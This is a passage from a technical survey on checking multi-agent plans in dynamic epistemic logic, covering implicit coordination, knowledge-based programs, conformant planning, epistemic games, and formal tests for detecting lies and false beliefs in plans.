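The translation is much faster when the goal has many conditions, but much of its advantage on smaller goals comes from irrelevant facts. With those facts removed, EFP 2.0 is about ten times as fast on the two-condition goal at depth 2. These times also include the search for a plan, so they don't show how the two methods compare at checking an existing plan.

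Improvements in classical planning directly benefit planning that depends on what other agents know. On one problem about when agents should pass on information, a newer classical planner took 18 seconds, while its predecessor took 1,608.

Greater depth quickly makes the list too long. In another test problem, agents in a corridor announce secrets to anyone within earshot. With five agents and a maximum depth of 3, the translation has 2,262 facts, and the tool finds an eight-step plan in under five seconds. At depth 5, the translation has 222,262 facts and takes almost half an hour to produce, and the planner then runs out of memory. Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2.

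The method also excludes "or" inside beliefs. It can represent that the daughter believes her father has the present, but not that she believes the present is at one post office or the other. It also cannot directly represent that b believes a knows whether p, because this means that a knows p or a knows ¬p. The plan with the letter fails because of such a belief. A list without "or" has no entry from which b could conclude that a knows p, so the check will approve a plan that gives the secret away unless the modeller adds the inference by hand.

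## Plans that several agents carry out on their own knowledge

Most of the checks so far test whether a plan works in the actual world, but the agent who has to act often cannot tell which world that is. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example about two friends. Anne is away, and the key to her apartment is under the doormat. Bob wants to borrow the apartment but does not know where the key is. The goal is for Bob to have the key, and the plan's only step is for him to try to take it from under the mat.

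A checker with complete information accepts this plan, because the key is under the mat and Bob will get it if he looks there. But Bob has no particular reason to look. A plan can fail even when its actions would achieve the goal, if the agent who must act does not know that an action is possible or that it will help.

### Checking from one agent's viewpoint

To check a plan from agent a's viewpoint, the checker marks every world that a considers possible and then runs the usual procedure. The plan passes only if it works from all of these worlds. This amounts to putting K_a in front of the formula for the plan:

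K_a ((α₁)) … ((αₙ)) φ

Here ((α))φ is the earlier ⟨α⟩φ with the added requirement that φ hold whichever of α's marked events occurs.

Let m stand for "the key is under the mat" and h for "Bob has the key". The initial state has an actual world w, where m is true, and a world v, where m is false. Bob cannot tell w and v apart, but the other agents can. His action, try-take, has two marked events, e and f. He gets the key in e, which requires m, and nothing happens in f, which requires ¬m.

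| Viewpoint | Marked worlds before | Marked worlds after | Does h hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-seeing checker | w | (w, e) | yes |
| Anne | w | (w, e) | yes |
| Bob | w, v | (w, e), (v, f) | no, it fails at (v, f) |

Bob knows that he can try, since f covers the case where the key is not there, but he does not know that trying will get him the key. If the modeller had described the action as "take the key", with e as its only event, Bob's check would already fail at the applicability test, because the action is impossible at v.

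### Plans that branch on what an agent learns

After Bob looks under the mat, he will know whether he has the key. A branching plan can use this knowledge by specifying different next steps for different results, but a fixed sequence of actions cannot.

Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, give an example with three components, any of which may be broken. The agent knows that component 1 works if and only if 2 and 3 both work, and that 2 and 3 do not both work. Component 1 must therefore be broken, along with at least one of the others. The agent can test a component or repair it, and wants all three to work. This plan achieves the goal:

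```
repair 1
test 2
if the test shows that 2 is broken:
    repair 2
    test 3
    if the test shows that 3 is broken: repair 3
otherwise:
    repair 3
```

The checker starts with three marked worlds: only component 2 works, only component 3 works, or no component works. After each test, it separates the marked worlds by result and follows each branch. If component 2 works, the only world left is one where 3 is broken, so the agent can repair 3 without testing it. If component 2 is broken, two worlds are left, and the agent needs the second test to tell them apart. Every branch ends with all three components working, so the plan passes.

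An agent must be able to tell which branch of a plan to follow. It cannot follow "If 3 is broken, repair it" if it has not tested component 3 and cannot work out its condition. For branching plans with several agents, Engesser and colleagues therefore require each agent to do the same thing in any two situations it cannot tell apart. The agent must also know that the action is applicable.

### Knowledge-based programs

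A knowledge-based program meets the first of these requirements automatically, because its conditions are about the agent's own knowledge, as in "if you know p, do this". An agent with S5 knowledge always knows whether such a condition holds. The following program, adapted from Lang and Zanuttini's example, does the same job as the plan above:

```
for each component i from 1 to 3:
    if you do not know whether i works: test i
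    if you know that i is broken: repair i
```

With the starting knowledge described above, the program produces the same actions as the branching plan. If the agent starts with different knowledge, the program adapts, but the branching plan may repair components that already work. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, point out that a nearly identical program succeeds whatever the agent knows at the start. They also give a program for the computer game Minesweeper that repeatedly goes through the squares and clicks on each one the player knows is free of mines. An ordinary plan would need separate branches for the different numbers a click can reveal.

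Working through every possible series of test results turns any terminating knowledge-based program into an ordinary branching plan. But Lang and Zanuttini prove that the ordinary plan must sometimes be exponentially longer. In their proof, a program without loops reads a hidden propositional formula, then either establishes that it is unsatisfiable or sets the formula's variables to make it true. The program contains instructions such as "if you know that the formula and x₁ are not both true, make x₁ false". Evaluating the condition in one of these instructions can require solving a satisfiability problem.

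An ordinary plan branches only on the result of the latest test, so each step takes little computation. If a loop-free ordinary plan of polynomial length could do the same job, it would solve satisfiability for all such formulas of a given size in polynomial time, which is probably impossible.

For programs with loops, the gap holds without any unproved assumption. Lang and Zanuttini use a program whose length is polynomial in n but whose only run has 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 steps. An ordinary plan of polynomial length has at most exponentially many configurations (a position in the plan plus values for the variables). It cannot run for that long without repeating one, and then it might never stop. A knowledge-based program can run longer because the agent's knowledge acts as extra memory. Five facts give only 32 possible worlds, but more than four billion nonempty sets of worlds that an agent might consider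 possible.

This brevity makes verification harder. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, a 2012 conference paper by Lang and Zanuttini, establishes the following complexity results for verification when a formula describes the agent's initial knowledge.

| Type of plan | Cost of verification |
|---|---|
| Ordinary branching plan without loops | in coNP |
| Knowledge-based program without loops | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
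| Knowledge-based program with loops | EXPSPACE-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. For an ordinary plan, the proof is a run that fails to reach the goal. A failed run of a loop-free knowledge-based program is also short, but confirming that the program would produce that run requires solving satisfiability problems. The typical Π₂ᵖ-complete problem is to decide whether a formula of the form ∀x₁…∀xₚ ∃y₁…∃y_q ψ is true.

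To prove hardness, Lang and Zanuttini use a program that tests x₁ to xₚ in turn, with the goal that the agent still considers ψ possible. This goal holds after every combination of results exactly when the quantified formula is true. The program has no branches, so it is also an ordinary plan. The coNP result can therefore apply only to goals that do not require ignorance. Knowledge-based programs are hard to check even without goals that require ignorance, because a branch condition can test whether the agent still considers ψ possible.

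Carrying out these programs also takes more computation. Zanuttini and colleagues show that an agent can evaluate a condition using a number of calls to a satisfiability solver that is logarithmic in the size of the input. They consider this reasonable for many applications, and note that an agent can unfold part of the program in advance. Saffidine, Schwarzentruber and Zanuttini (2018), in *Knowledge-Based Policies for Qualitative Decentralized POMDPs*, extend the approach to several agents and find the same trade-off, in which shorter programs require more reasoning during execution.

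### Checking a plan without feedback

Some agents have to act without learning anything on the way. Finding a fixed sequence that works despite uncertainty about the starting point is called conformant planning. Yu, Li and Wang (2016), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning*, reduce it to model checking, using the idea behind DEL but a simpler kind of model. Their example is a spy in a hotel who has a map but has lost track of where he is:

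```
        6      7 safe   8 safe
        ↑      ↑        ↑
1  →    2  →   3   →    4 safe  →  5
```

The spy is at 2 or 3 and can move right or up. The model consists of the map and the set of positions he considers possible, and each move updates the whole set.

| Plan | Positions he considers possible afterwards | Does he know he is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| right | 3, 4 | no |
| up | 6, 7 | no |
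| right, then up | 7, 8 | yes |

Checking the last plan means evaluating K⟨right⟩⟨up⟩safe in the initial model. The formula is true when, from every position the spy considers possible, he can move right and then up, and will then be safe.

What the spy knows at a position depends on how he got there. If he starts at 3 and knows it, he will know that he is safe after moving right to 4. If he starts at 3 but thinks he may be at 2, he will reach 4 without knowing that he is safe. An ordinary model checker might label each position on the map with the formulas that are true there, but those labels can't capture knowledge that depends on the route. Yu and colleagues' algorithms therefore track the set of possible positions as well as the actual one.

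The language also has tests, choices and repetition. A test followed by an action can represent "if you know p, do this", so the language covers knowledge-based programs. With repetition, a formula can also express that some sequence of moves is a conformant plan, so model checking can also determine whether this single agent has such a plan. Model checking is PSPACE-complete without repetition and takes at most exponential time with it. The formulas that express conformant planning can be checked using polynomial memory.

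Earlier work had shown that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. Yu and colleagues explain that the input size in that result is the number of facts that describe a situation, while in theirs it is the number of positions on the map, which can be exponentially larger.

### Implicitly coordinated plans

When a plan relies on another agent to act, the planner has to check it from that agent's viewpoint too. Anne knows that the key is under the mat, so a plan in which Bob tries to take it passes when she checks it only from her own viewpoint. She finds the problem when she checks it from Bob's, because he may not know where the key is.

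Engesser and colleagues assign each action an owner, the agent who can carry it out. They call a plan implicitly coordinated if the owner of the first action knows two things: that the action is applicable, and that the rest of the plan will then be implicitly coordinated. An empty plan counts if the goal already holds. If oᵢ is the owner of αᵢ, the whole condition is:

K_o₁ ((α₁)) K_o₂ ((α₂)) … K_oₙ ((αₙ)) φ

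This is a formula about the initial state, so testing for implicit coordination is another model-checking problem. The step-by-step procedure stays the same, except that before each action the checker also marks every world that the action's owner considers possible from any marked world.

Anne can repair the plan by calling Bob to tell him where the key is. Engesser and colleagues model the call as a public announcement of m.

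| Plan | Action | Owner | Marked worlds when the owner acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | try-take | Bob | w, v | fails, since Bob gets no key at v |
| Repaired | announce m | Anne | w | removes v |
| | try-take | Bob | w | Bob has the key |

The coordination is implicit because Anne does not have to tell Bob what to do or agree on a plan with him. Once he knows where the key is, he can work out the rest for himself.

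The test also catches the mistake, described earlier, of having an agent announce a fact they do not know, because the K in front of the announcement requires that agent to know the fact.

A plan with n actions adds only n levels of nested knowledge to the goal. Agents who take turns can therefore coordinate without the common knowledge that the two generals need for a simultaneous attack.

Whether a plan passes can also depend on who is assessing it. In another example, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can hand it only to agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 know that the letter is for one of them, but only someone who holds it can read the name on it. The plan is for agent 1 to hand the letter to agent 2, who then hands it to agent 3. This plan passes from agent 1's viewpoint, because agent 1 knows that agent 2 will read the name before having to act. It fails from agent 2's viewpoint at the start,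 because as far as agent 2 knows, the letter might be for agent 2. Agent 2 can instead accept in advance a branching plan in which agent 2 keeps the letter if it is for agent 2 and otherwise hands it to agent 3.

Engesser and colleagues also tested their planner on the Russian cards problem. Alice and Bob each hold three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve holds the last one. Alice and Bob must tell each other their hands through public announcements, without Eve learning who holds any of their cards. Alice has 0, 1 and 2. The researchers required her to begin by listing five possible hands, including her own, and Bob to reply by naming Eve's card. Alice had 46,376 lists to choose from, and the planner took about two hours to find a solution:

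012, 034, 156, 236, 245

The list has to work in all four worlds that Alice considers possible, in which Eve has 3, 4, 5 or 6. Each of the four false hands contains two of these cards. Bob holds three of the four cards, so he has at least one card from each false hand and can rule them all out. Eve's card appears in exactly two of the five hands on the list, so she can rule out only those two. If she has 3, for example, the remaining hands are 012, 156 and 245. Each of the other six cards is in at least one of these hands but not in all three, so Eve cannot tell who holds any of them.

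### When agents plan separately

An implicitly coordinated plan relies on everyone following it, or at least finding a compatible one. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when each agent makes its own plan. In the study, each agent knows that its plan would succeed if everyone followed it.

A lazy agent prefers plans in which others act. Suppose two lazy agents could each reach the goal with a single action. Each plans for the other to act, so neither does. This is a deadlock, in which the goal is still reachable but every agent is waiting for another to act.

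Eager agents prefer plans in which they act themselves, which prevents deadlocks but can lead them to undo each other's actions forever. For example, suppose a chess piece is on the middle square of a row of five, and the goal is to move it to either end. Agent 1 can only move it left, and agent 2 can only move it right. If agent 1 moves it left, agent 2 may move it back to the middle, and agent 1 may then move it left again.

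Bolander and colleagues solve this with optimally eager agents, who choose the shortest plan and prefer to act themselves only to break ties. Once agent 1 has moved the piece left, the piece is one step from the left end and three from the right, so agent 2's shortest plan is to let agent 1 finish.

The agents also have to measure length correctly. Suppose the piece is on square 3, but agent 1 thinks it may be on 4 and agent 2 thinks it may be on 2. In the worst case agent 1 considers possible, going right takes two moves and going left takes three, so agent 1 waits for agent 2. Agent 2 reasons the same way in the opposite direction, and they deadlock. Bolander and colleagues avoid this by measuring each step from the viewpoint of the agent who would take it. Both directions then take three moves, and because they tie, each agent prefers its own action.

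They prove that optimally eager agents always succeed if they all have the same information throughout and their plans cover every situation from which success is still possible. With different information, the agents can still fail. Suppose both ends of the row are targets, but agent 1 is sure only about the left end and agent 2 only about the right. Each can guarantee success only by moving the piece in its own direction, so they may undo each other's moves forever. (The printed goal formula requires the piece to be at both ends at once, but the argument needs it to reach only one target.)

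Changing the agents' preferences cannot help in this example, because each has only one action that it knows will lead to the goal. Bolander and colleagues show that for every group of two or more agents, whatever their types, there is a solvable problem that the group can fail to solve. So a reviewer who has checked each agent's plan separately still has to check what happens when the agents carry out their different plans together.

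Communication can help, as in another example where two robots have to get past each other in a small space and neither is sure of the other's destination. They are guaranteed to succeed if the right robot moves first and whichever robot arrives first signals this, for instance by powering down. This takes seven moves, compared with five when both destinations are known. The authors also suggest letting agents learn from one another's choices. If agent 2 assumed that agent 1 was acting sensibly, it could infer from agent 1's move to the left that there was a target on that side.

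### Plans against opponents

Some plans must succeed even though other agents are trying to stop them. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber, 2019) treats this problem as a game in which players take turns choosing actions described by event models. A strategy specifies a player's next action after every possible history of the game. It wins if it eventually reaches the goal whatever the opponents do.

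In the simpler version, a controller plays against an environment, both see everything, and the agents whose knowledge matters only watch. In the other version, the agents themselves play, and a team of them has to win with each member acting only on what it knows. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a winning strategy exists, with ordinary plan existence for comparison.

| Who chooses the actions | Public announcements | Public actions that can change facts | Actions with only propositional conditions | All actions |
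|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner, no opponent | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Controller against environment | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| Team against opponents | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable |

Public actions keep these games decidable because they never add worlds, so only finitely many states can arise. Propositional actions can add worlds without limit. An algorithm can still solve the controller's game, but its time bound is doubly exponential for goals of modal depth 1, and each further level of depth adds another exponential.

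When agents are the players, their strategies must be uniform, meaning that a player does the same thing after any two histories it cannot tell apart. Suppose an opponent secretly puts a key either under the mat or in a flowerpot, and Bob has time to look in only one place. "Look where the key is" would always win, but Bob cannot follow it because the two situations look the same to him. Under a uniform strategy, he looks in the same place in both situations, so the opponent can win by hiding the key in the other place. Without the uniformity requirement, a check would accept strategies that depend on information the player does not have.

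A player can have a uniform strategy without knowing that it will work. In the original example, "try the mat" is uniform because it is the same action in both worlds Bob considers possible, but it is not implicitly coordinated because it fails in one of them.

For teams, the problem is undecidable even with only propositional actions and two players against one. The proof uses a game in which the opponent feeds two bits into a simple machine each round. One team member sees only the first bit and the other sees only the second, and each then enters a bit of their own without knowing what the other has seen. The team wins if the machine reaches certain states. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether the team has a winning strategy.

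With propositional actions, the problem becomes decidable again if the team's information is hierarchical, meaning that the members can be ordered so that each can tell apart every pair of situations that the next can. The two players in the proof cannot be ordered this way, because each sees a bit that the other doesn't.

These results concern whether a winning strategy exists. A reviewer can still follow every possible reply by the opponents to check whether a proposed strategy wins within a fixed number of rounds, although the number of replies may grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

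## Plans that persuade, correct or deceive

Most of the plans so far give agents information they lack. Others aim to correct an agent's false belief or to create one. The standard check can accept such a plan even when it persuades nobody.

### When a plan passes for an empty reason

Suppose p is true but agent a is sure it is false. The state has an actual world w, where p is true, and a world v, where p is false. From both worlds, a considers only v possible. The plan is to announce p publicly, and the goal is K_a p.

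The announcement has a single event e with precondition p, so only the world (w, e) remains after the update. Agent a's only link from w led to v, which the update removed, so a now considers no world possible. K_a p is then true because a considers no world possible where p is false, and the check accepts the plan. But K_a ¬p is true for the same reason. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) works through a similar example and concludes that the agent "believes everything".

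The fault comes from product update itself. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) point out in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* that an update can turn a KD45 state, in which everyone's beliefs are consistent, into one that is not KD45. This cannot happen when the state and the actions both satisfy S5, because each agent always considers the actual world possible.

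The problem can arise without anyone lying. In the two-announcement plan, the first action privately tells a that p, which leaves b with the false belief that a does not know p. Suppose a then publicly and truthfully announces that it knows p. K_a p was false in every world b considered possible, so the announcement leaves b with no possible worlds. If the goal is K_b K_a p, the check accepts the plan.

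To fix this, the checker must also test ¬K_a ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. This formula is true exactly when agent a considers at least one world possible. It is false at (w, e), so the checker now rejects the plan to correct agent a.

This test detects the fault without any theory of how people change their minds, because an agent's missing links are visible in the state. It does not predict what agent a would believe after hearing the news. A failed test means only that the model gives no usable answer, and a real listener might still be convinced.

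Once an agent has no links from the actual world, product update cannot create any, so a single test at the end of the plan is enough to find the fault. Testing after each step also identifies the action that caused it.

Goals with nested beliefs need a wider test. Suppose b knows that p is true and that a is mistaken. After the public announcement, b considers only (w, e) possible, where a has no links. K_a p is vacuously true there, so K_b K_a p is true even though b's own beliefs are consistent. To rule this out, the checker can require every agent to have a link from every world reachable from a marked one. This test also catches the EPDDL error described earlier, where the links for an observability type are not declared.

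### A lie as an event model

Van Ditmarsch defines a lie by what the speaker believes. Someone who says p is truthful if she believes p, lies if she believes ¬p, and bluffs if she has no view. A truthful speaker can therefore say something false by mistake, and a liar can accidentally say something true. The definition leaves out the intention to deceive.

In the parcel example, suppose the mother does not have the parcel yet but tells her husband that she does, so that he will not make the trip. With m for the mother and h for the husband, van Ditmarsch's event model looks like this:

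| Event | Precondition | Mother's link | Husband's link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful statement (t) | K_m p | to t | to t |
| Lie (l) | K_m ¬p | to l | to t |
| Bluff | ¬K_m p ∧ ¬K_m ¬p | to the bluff | to t |

The mother knows which event is occurring. The husband takes all three for a truthful statement.

At the start, p is false, so the actual world is v. The mother knows this, but her husband considers both w and v possible. In each world, she knows whether p is true, so the bluff cannot occur in either, and the update leaves two worlds.

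| World | Is p true? | Worlds the mother considers possible | Worlds the husband considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v, l) (actual) | no | (v, l) | (w, t) |
| (w, t) | yes | (w, t) | (w, t) |

The husband now believes p and believes that his wife believes it. If the goal is for him to believe p while p is false (K_h p ∧ ¬p), the plan achieves it. The plan also passes the consistency test, because he still considers at least one world possible. A successful lie leaves the listener's beliefs consistent, so detecting it requires a different test.

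### Testing for false beliefs after every step

A checker can test whether a plan deceives agent b about φ by evaluating K_b φ ∧ ¬φ after every step. The formula is true when b believes φ and φ is false. The checker should run the consistency test first, because an agent with no links counts as believing every false statement.

Testing only whether a plan reaches its goal can miss a deception that the plan later covers up. Suppose the mother's original goal is to have the parcel, for her husband to know she has it, and for her daughter not to know. She falsely tells her husband on the phone that she has the parcel, and then collects it. Her daughter notices neither step, so the plan meets the goal even though the mother lied to her husband.

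| After | p | K_h p | K_h p ∧ ¬p | K_d p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | false | false | false | false |
| the phone call | false | true | true | false |
| the collection | true | true | false | false |

The standard check accepts the plan because its final state meets the goal. Only the test after the phone call detects the husband's false belief. The order matters because if the post office is closed, the husband is left with that false belief. She can avoid this by collecting the parcel before she calls.

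The false belief disappeared here because the fact changed. If no action changes p, an agent who falsely believes p will still believe it at the end of the plan, since product update never brings back a world that the agent has ruled out. For such facts, one test for false belief at the end is enough.

Goals often leave out the belief that matters. Van Ditmarsch gives an example using the consecutive-numbers puzzle without an upper limit. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, and Bill then lies that he knows hers. He could know it only if he had 1, so Anne wrongly concludes that he does and sincerely announces that she knows his number. Bill had been unsure whether she had 2 or 4. With 4, she would have recognised his lie, so he now knows that she has 2, and what he said has become true.

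If the plan's goal is for Bill to learn Anne's number, it succeeds, but checking that goal does not show that Anne has been misled. A test for whether she falsely believes that Bill has 1 would detect this from the second step onwards. The precondition of Anne's last announcement must also require her beliefs to be consistent. In the world where Anne has 4, Bill's lie leaves her with no links, so the formula for "Anne knows Bill's number" is vacuously true there, and without the consistency requirement Bill cannot rule that world out.

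The reviewer has to choose which φ to test. For plain facts, two tests per agent and fact are enough, one for believing the fact when it is false and one for disbelieving it when it is true. To test for every kind of false belief at once, the checker can merge bisimilar worlds and see whether the agent has a link from the actual world back to that same world. If the link exists, all the agent's beliefs are true. If it is missing, at least one expressible belief is false. This test is often too strict, because many harmless plans leave someone mistaken about what others have heard.

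These tests detect false beliefs whatever their cause, including honest mistakes. To detect lying as van Ditmarsch defines it, the reviewer has to test whether the speaker believed the statement was false just before making it.

### Letting listeners reject news or revise their beliefs

The tests above expose faults, but predicting what a mistaken agent will believe requires a model of how that agent handles news that contradicts its beliefs. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of listener. In the first example, a is sure that p is false and hears that it is true. The three kinds of listener respond as follows.

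| Listener | Response to the announcement | Is K_a p true? | Are a's beliefs consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | adds p to its existing beliefs | yes, for an empty reason | no |
| Sceptical | ignores the announcement | no | yes |
| Revising | gives up ¬p and accepts p | yes | yes |

Modelling a sceptical listener requires only one extra event, in which a hears p and rejects it. This event has the precondition K_a ¬p and an a-link to itself. The event in which a accepts p now has the precondition ¬K_a ¬p. In the example, only the rejection can occur, so a's beliefs stay the same and the plan fails. Verification remains in PSPACE because this is still an ordinary event model.

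A listener who gives up a belief needs alternatives to replace it. Plausibility models provide them by ordering the worlds from more to less plausible for each agent, who believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. They also define conditional belief, what an agent would believe given some new information. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) uses such models to represent a person's false beliefs.

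In the first example, agent a would consider both w and v possible but find v more plausible, and so believe ¬p. The announcement removes v, leaving w, so a believes p and the plan works. A true announcement always leaves the agent at least one possible world, because the ordering always includes the actual world. For a lie, the update can rank the worlds where the statement is true as most plausible instead of deleting the others.

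The ordering is an extra input, and the verdict can depend on it. Suppose an agent believes that a present is at home and then learns that it is not. The agent will next look in whichever of two post offices comes first in its ordering. Before it learns this, the agent believes the present is at home under either ordering, so a reviewer who knows only that belief cannot tell whether the plan will work.

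Evaluating a belief in a given plausibility model takes polynomial time, because the checker only has to find the most plausible worlds and evaluate the belief there. Verifying a whole plan is still PSPACE-hard, because de Haan and van de Pol's hardness result applies to ordinary S5 planning, the special case in which every agent finds all its possible worlds and events equally plausible.

### What a reasonable revision should preserve

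Revising one agent's beliefs can have side effects on other agents' beliefs. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions for how a single agent should revise its beliefs. The adapted postulates are used to judge methods that revise an ordinary epistemic state, without plausibility orderings. One requires the agent to believe the new information after the revision. Another requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent unless the new information is itself contradictory, and a third requires that no other agent's beliefs become inconsistent.

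These conditions still allow drastic methods. Thielscher and Son's full-meet operator adds news that fits the agent's beliefs. If the news conflicts with them, the operator first resets everyone to a state in which nobody believes anything except logical truths, and then adds the news. This operator satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates. Suppose, however, that b believes q, and someone tells a first p and then ¬p. The second message conflicts with the first and triggers a reset, so b stops believing q despite hearing neither message. If a had heard only ¬p and had no earlier view about p, b would still believe q. The reset can also require a lot of computation, because the new state has a world for every combination of facts, which means more than a million worlds for 20 facts.

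The event-model operator is less drastic. When agent a believes the opposite of the news, the operator changes the relevant facts in each world that a considers possible and leaves other agents' beliefs about the facts unchanged. It also satisfies the adapted AGM postulates. Each revision uses a model with five events, so it multiplies the number of worlds by at most five.

The postulates cover only beliefs about facts, and Thielscher and Son leave nested beliefs to future work. This gap matters even with one agent. In the running example, the event-model operator makes agent a believe p, but agent a also believes that it believes ¬p, because its links from the altered world lead back to the old state. A plan that needs K_a K_a p would therefore fail.

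A simpler version of the operator alters every world that a considers possible, even if a was only unsure. Thielscher and Son state that this version satisfies all their postulates, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a believes that a present and its receipt are either both at home or both at the post office, and then learns that the present is at home. One of the postulates requires a to conclude that the receipt is at home too. The operator instead creates a world where the present is at home and the receipt is at the post office, so a plan that relies on a to find the receipt would fail.

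### Basing beliefs on what agents have seen

Another way to handle false beliefs is to derive them from what each agent has observed, without possible worlds. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin assume that agents know what they are currently observing and otherwise keep believing the last thing they saw. Their state is a list of facts, as in classical planning, with extra entries for beliefs. These entries record whether an agent has a true belief about a fact and whether it has a "mere belief" about it, meaning one that current observation does not support.

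The Sally–Anne task, a psychological test of whether children understand false beliefs, illustrates this. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The last row of the table adds a step in which Sally looks at the marble again.

| After | Is the marble in the basket? | Does Sally have a true belief? | Is it a mere belief? | Sally's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
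| the start | yes | yes | no | knows by observing |
| Sally leaves | yes | yes | yes | right by luck |
| Anne moves the marble | no | no | yes | mistaken |
| Sally looks again | no | yes | no | knows by observing |

When Sally looks again, her observation overrides her false belief, so the model can handle the conflict that breaks product update. It also covers what agents believe about one another. If Sally looks through a window without Anne noticing, she learns where the marble is, but Anne still believes that Sally is mistaken. Anne's plan to deceive Sally then fails, even though Anne believes it has worked. A reviewer therefore has to test Sally's actual belief, not Anne's belief about it.

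Engesser and colleagues translate their problems into classical planning with only polynomial growth, so checking a plan takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. They get these results by limiting beliefs to depth 2 and excluding communication. Their model can therefore represent correcting people by showing them something, or deceiving them by moving things when they aren't looking, but not persuading them with words.

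Perspective-based models also start from observation, but they store the whole history of states. In the justified perspective model that Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky introduced in 2023, an agent believes what it sees and, for anything out of sight, the last value it saw. A conflicting observation replaces the old value, so the agent's beliefs stay consistent. To evaluate "b believes that a believes φ", the checker reconstructs the history as b believes it happened, then uses that to reconstruct the history as a would believe it happened.

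This assumes that things stay the same while nobody is watching. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) removes the assumption by letting agents predict how unseen values change. In one example, agent a has a secret number that increases by 1 at every time step. It truthfully tells b and c that the number is 4 at time 1 and 6 at time 3. After c leaves the room, a lies to b at time 6, saying the number is 7 when it is 9. At time 7, agent c, who missed the lie, continues the earlier pattern and correctly believes the number is 10. Agent b extends a straight line through the last two values it heard and believes the number is 7.33.

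Whether a deception works can depend on the prediction rule. In another example, agent a truthfully tells the others its number three times, first as 4, then 6, then 8. After a leaves, c tells b that the number is 20. One step later, the true number is 12. Hu and colleagues compare what b would believe at that point under three prediction rules.

| How b predicts the number | What b believes | Does the lie work? |
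|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the last two values | 24 | yes |
| Linear regression on all the values | 20.24 | yes |
| The pattern that fits most of the values | 12 | no |

(The paper prints 20 for the first rule, but its formula gives 24.)

Evaluating a formula takes polynomial time if the functions for observation and prediction do, and the time grows only in proportion to the depth of nesting. This speed requires leaving out some detail. The model gives each agent either a single value for a variable or none, so it cannot represent someone who has narrowed the present's location down to two post offices.

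### Whether the listener trusts the speaker

None of these methods determines whether a listener will believe a particular speaker. Van Ditmarsch models how an agent incorporates new information, but not what made that information acceptable. He argues for trust as the default because lies take effort to detect, so people usually believe what they hear. In some settings, the opposite assumption is better. *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2012) analyses Liar's Dice, a game in which players expect each other to lie and never simply believe what another player says.

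In an event model, the listener's links determine whether he trusts the speaker. The husband believed the lie about the parcel because his only link from each event led to the truthful statement. If he cannot tell a truthful statement from a lie, he has links to both. After the phone call he still considers both (v, l) and (w, t) possible, so he has learned nothing about the parcel and the lie fails. A truthful call would also fail to convince him, so a plan in which he must believe his wife requires him to trust her even when she is honest.

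A reviewer can run the check with a trusting, a suspicious and a sceptical listener in turn. If the verdict changes, it depends on an assumption about the listener that needs evidence from outside the model, such as experiments that measure how often people or language models adopt a suggested belief.

### Agents who draw every conclusion

All these methods also assume logical omniscience, the idealisation that agents draw every logical consequence of what they believe. Thielscher and Son require this explicitly in one of their postulates, which states that revised beliefs must include all their consequences.

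Van Ditmarsch contrasts two kinds of mistake. The first is believing something false, which the models represent. The second is saying that q is true while believing both p and that p rules out q. Modelling the second would require a theory of limited reasoning, which he does not attempt.

This matters because much persuasion consists of reasoning with people. In these models, a listener who accepts an argument's premises already believes its conclusion, so announcing the conclusion removes no worlds and has no effect. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will therefore leave out the explanation, even if a real listener needs it. To guard against this, the reviewer can list the inferences the plan relies on and add a step that states each one. These steps change nothing in the model, so they cannot make a passing plan fail.

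The assumption also affects deception. Suppose a liar's story contradicts something the listener knows, but only through a long chain of reasoning. The listener in the model notices the contradiction immediately, and then either has inconsistent beliefs, rejects the story or revises other beliefs. A real listener may never notice the contradiction. A lie that fails in the model can therefore succeed in practice, so its failure there is weak evidence that people are safe from it.

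## When the claim is that no plan exists

Checking a given plan always produces an answer, though it may take a long time. Other claims are about every possible plan, such as "Bill can never learn Anne's number" or "nobody can get the parcel home without the daughter finding out". One working plan refutes such a claim, but confirming it requires ruling out infinitely many plans, because a plan can repeat actions and be any length.

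An algorithm can search for a plan by checking the empty plan, then every plan of one action, then every plan of two, and so on. If a working plan exists, the search finds it after finitely many checks. If none exists, there is always a longer plan to try, and the search may never stop. A long search without success therefore doesn't show that no plan exists.

Plan existence is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every task whether a plan exists. People can still often prove whether a particular task has one.

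### Proving a "no" in a particular case

A search can confirm that no plan exists if it runs out of new states. Suppose Anne and Bill's puzzle again uses numbers from 0 to 6, but Anne has 4 and Bill has 3. The plan that worked for 2 and 1 fails here, but another might work. The search tries every true announcement in every state it finds, and treats bisimilar states as the same.

| State | Possible pairs (Anne, Bill) | Announcement that changes the state | Does Bill know Anne's number? |
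|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six | "Anne does not know" leads to state 2 | no |
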